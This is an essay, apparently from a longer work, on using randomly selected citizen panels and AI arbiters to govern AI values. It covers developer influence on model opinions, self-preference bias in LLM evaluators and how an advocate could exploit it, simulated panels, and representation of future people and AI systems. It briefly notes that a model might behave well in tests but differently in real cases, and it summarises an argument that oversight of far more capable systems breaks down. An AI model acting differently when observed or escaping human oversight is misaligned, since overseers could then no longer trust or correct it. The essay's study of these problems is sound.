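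A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate majority opinion to within about 3 percentage points, but it can easily miss a very small sect. Agreement with a company's draft is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may accept a rule they would never have thought of themselves.

Meta came closer to sortition. It ran forums in which 6,000 randomly selected users discussed bullying in virtual worlds, according to *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). But Meta selected only from its own users, so people who had left because of bullying could not take part.

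In all these exercises, the company chose the topic and decided what to do with the answers. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI. Feedback can do this only to a limited extent while the company is free to reject it. The exercises may reduce the shared bias of a developer's staff by showing them where the public disagrees, but the company still chooses who decides and still has an interest in the result. A firm could go further by promising in advance to accept a panel's verdict and letting an outside body choose the question and the panel's members.

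Landemore and colleagues want the UN to commission a global assembly on AI, which would agree on a bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would then write specific policies. They would leave the design to several groups, including leaders in AI and people who had served on earlier assemblies. This would give developers less control than they have over their own consultations, though leaders in AI could still influence the agenda. (Landemore was advising an OpenAI programme on public input at the time.)

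Other organisations have held randomly selected assemblies on AI. In 2025, the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, held one for French-speaking Switzerland, using 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that questions about AI should not be left to technology companies, experts or politicians alone. That is a good reason to include the public, but it does not settle how much power a panel should have over these groups.

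### How a developer's values reach an AI verdict

An AI arbiter could hear a case in minutes and would not need a salary, but it would not be independent of its developer. The developer chooses the text the model learns from. People then rate the model's answers, or another model rates them using principles the developer wrote, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Whoever runs the model can also add instructions that its users do not see.

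The ratings can change a model's apparent opinions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of Americans. After training on human ratings, models gave answers closer to those of liberal and highly educated people. A model's instructions can also change its apparent opinions. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI then changed the instructions. Users could see these searches, but they could not have seen a preference the model had learned in training.

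In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed about 10,000 Americans the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. The participants thought most of the models leaned left, and they noticed less slant after the researchers told the models to be neutral. These ratings measure perception, and an answer that looks slanted can still be correct. The result suggests that a developer, honest or dishonest, could use a short instruction to change how partisan an AI arbiter appears.

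Models may also favour text written by AI. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models rate summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, even when people rated them equally good, and the preference was stronger in models better at recognising their own writing. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between products, research papers and films from written descriptions. The models chose the items with AI-written descriptions more often than people did.

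In an exclusion hearing, an advocate could exploit this bias by having the arbiter's own model write his arguments. The organisers could have one model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same style, though the rewriting might also change their content. The bias would be harder to remove in a dispute between humans and AI systems over resources. Developers have since replaced the models tested in these experiments, and the newer ones may have smaller or different biases.

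An AI arbiter has one advantage over a judge, which is that people can test it much more thoroughly. They could give it the case of the water containers a thousand times and change only who left them there. They could also describe two value systems, swap their names and check whether the verdict depended on the name or the doctrine. Such tests would reveal many kinds of favouritism but could not show whether the arbiter's idea of "abhorrent" was right. A model might also behave well in tests but differently in a real case.

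More copies of the same arbiter would not help, because they would all share its biases. The parties could instead draw an arbiter by lot from the models of rival developers, which would stop anyone from choosing a favourite. But the makeup of the pool would again affect the outcome. With one model from each of five developers, each developer has a 20% chance of supplying the arbiter. If one developer enters four slightly different versions of its model instead of one, its chance rises to 50%.

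### Experts, juries and algorithms in content moderation

An impartial arbiter could still fail if people rejected its authority. Pan and colleagues (2022) studied this on a smaller scale in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts, and told them that each decision had been made by paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The users rated expert panels as more legitimate than juries or algorithms, although the researchers had reason to expect juries to rank highest. Whether users agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

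The result suggests that calling a panel a "jury" will not necessarily make its verdict acceptable. But content moderation has changed a great deal since 2022, and people's opinions of experts, users and algorithms may have changed with it. The algorithms that most people knew then removed posts with little explanation, whereas a language model can now give detailed reasons and answer an objection. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written and rated by users. The experiment also measured whether people trusted a process, and they could easily trust a biased one. It is also unclear whom they would accept as an expert on abhorrent doctrines.

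Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a different problem, raised by an AI system that holds limited authority but is much more intelligent than the people it governs. Rost argues that existing institutions depend on the two sides having roughly comparable minds. A legislature can delegate power to a central bank, for example, because it can follow the bank's reasons, judge its results and take the power back.

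Rost tests the idea against six conditions that any authority should meet and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by keeping the system's authority within limits and helping the arrangement survive a crisis. The other two are harder to fix: people may be unable to understand the system's reasons or to contest its decisions effectively. Safeguards that normally work separately would also start to fail together, because each depends on people's ability to oversee the system.

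This is a theoretical argument about a system that does not exist, and it doesn't apply to an arbiter whose reasoning people can check. Where it does apply, the problem is worse than blind deference to a random panel, because a panel's members are no cleverer than other people, who can usually follow its published reasons.

### AI mediators and simulated panels

AI could also help human panels without replacing them. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024, *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*). Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question. The system drafts several possible group statements, predicts how each member would rank them and presents the one with the best combined ranking. The members then criticise it, and the system writes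 a revised version.

In experiments with several thousand people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were less divided afterwards. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiments don't show that the system would do better than a skilled professional.

A mediator like this could help a panel to write a list of grounds for exclusion. It would be less useful for the final vote, because the excluded group would lose everything and no wording could make that a compromise. The system could also steer the panel through its choice of drafts. If it considered 16 drafts and showed the panel only one, the members could reject that draft, but they couldn't know whether one of the other 15 was better. To guard against this, the organisers could publish all the drafts and run a second system from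 a rival developer.

In 2023, Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed simulating the panels. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* suggests recording groups of ordinary people as they discuss questions about values with help from AI. Developers would train a model on these recordings. When a new question arose, the model would simulate a discussion among a varied group of people and report the group's conclusion.

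Simulated panels are appealing because real ones are slow and expensive, while an AI system may face thousands of moral questions every day. Simulation would reduce the role of luck, since the organisers could simulate 10,000 panels instead of drawing one panel of 100, and see how often each verdict came up. It would also prevent anyone from bribing or threatening the members.

Simulated panels may all be slightly wrong in the same way. Suppose that after a discussion, 70% of real people would vote to exclude a value system, but only 62% of the model's simulated people would. If exclusion needs 67 votes out of 100, real panels would reach it 78% of the time and simulated ones only about 18% of the time. Running more simulations would estimate the second figure more precisely but would not bring it closer to the first. Someone who wanted to influence the result would also need to tamper with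 only one model.

Language models can imitate individuals fairly well in some respects. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed each participant for about two hours and gave the transcript to a model. The model predicted participants' answers to a social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But survey answers are much easier to imitate than the way a person changes their mind after arguing with a stranger. The reasoning of people in small sects may be the hardest to predict, because they rarely appear in the training data.

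Simulated panels therefore seem best as a rehearsal that could help organisers find ambiguous questions or missing arguments before a real panel meets. For everyday questions about a chatbot's behaviour, developers could use the simulation's answer and check a random sample of cases with real panels. A permanent exclusion is rare and important enough to justify the cost of a real panel.

### Setting values and investigating facts

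Panels are also better suited to some tasks in governing AI than to others. Deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept calls for moral discussion among people with different lives, and an assembly can spend weeks on it. An assembly can also judge whether a company or government acted within the agreed limits. Panels are less suited to finding out why an AI system malfunctioned, because investigators need specialised knowledge, may have to work within hours, and might handle information that is dangerous to share widely.

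An emergency combines both kinds of task. If officials have to decide whether to shut down a system tonight, they can't wait for a lottery. But an assembly could decide months earlier what officials may do in an emergency, and another could review their conduct afterwards.

An exclusion decision is mainly about values, which favours a panel, but it also depends on facts that lay people can't establish on their own. If someone accused a group of running computer simulations of beings that suffer, investigators would have to work out what the group's programs do, and philosophers and scientists might disagree about whether the simulated beings feel anything. Judges could rule on the evidence about the programs. The panel would then have to decide how much doubt about the beings' suffering to accept, which is a moral question.

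### Parties outside every pool

Future people may have more at stake in an exclusion decision than anyone alive, but a lottery can't select them. The usual remedy is a proxy who speaks or votes for them. Wales, for example, has a commissioner to protect the interests of future generations. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba tried a different approach, developed by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. It asked some residents to plan as though they were living in 2060, and those residents gave more weight to long-term projects than residents who planned as themselves.

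The Yahaba method fits well with sortition because a lottery could assign ten of a panel's 100 members to represent future people, so nobody would have to appoint them. If exclusion needed 67 votes and all ten proxies opposed it, supporters would need 67 of the other 90 votes, or about 74%. However, the proxies would still have present-day prejudices, and even if they remembered to consider the long term, they couldn't know what people will find abhorrent in a thousand years.

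Asking what future people would want is also problematic, because the verdict affects who will exist. If the panel admits a value system, its followers may have a billion descendants who are glad of the decision. If the panel excludes it, other people may live in their place and be equally glad. Counting the votes of future people could therefore support either verdict, depending on which future the panel imagines. Proxies are more useful when they defend interests that almost any future person would have, such as not being created in order to suffer.

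On some views, AI systems could have interests, and a pool that left them out would resemble the Athenian courts that judged slaves and foreigners without letting them serve. But it is unclear how to count AI systems if they are included. If every running copy of a model had the same chance as a person, a developer could start eight billion copies and expect to fill half the seats on a worldwide panel. Counting each model only once would prevent this, but developers could then release many slightly different models.

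A human advocate without a vote would avoid the counting problem and could challenge a panel that ignored an AI system's possible interests. The advocate would still struggle to find out what those interests were. Asking the system would not be enough, because the developer's training also shapes what the system says about itself.
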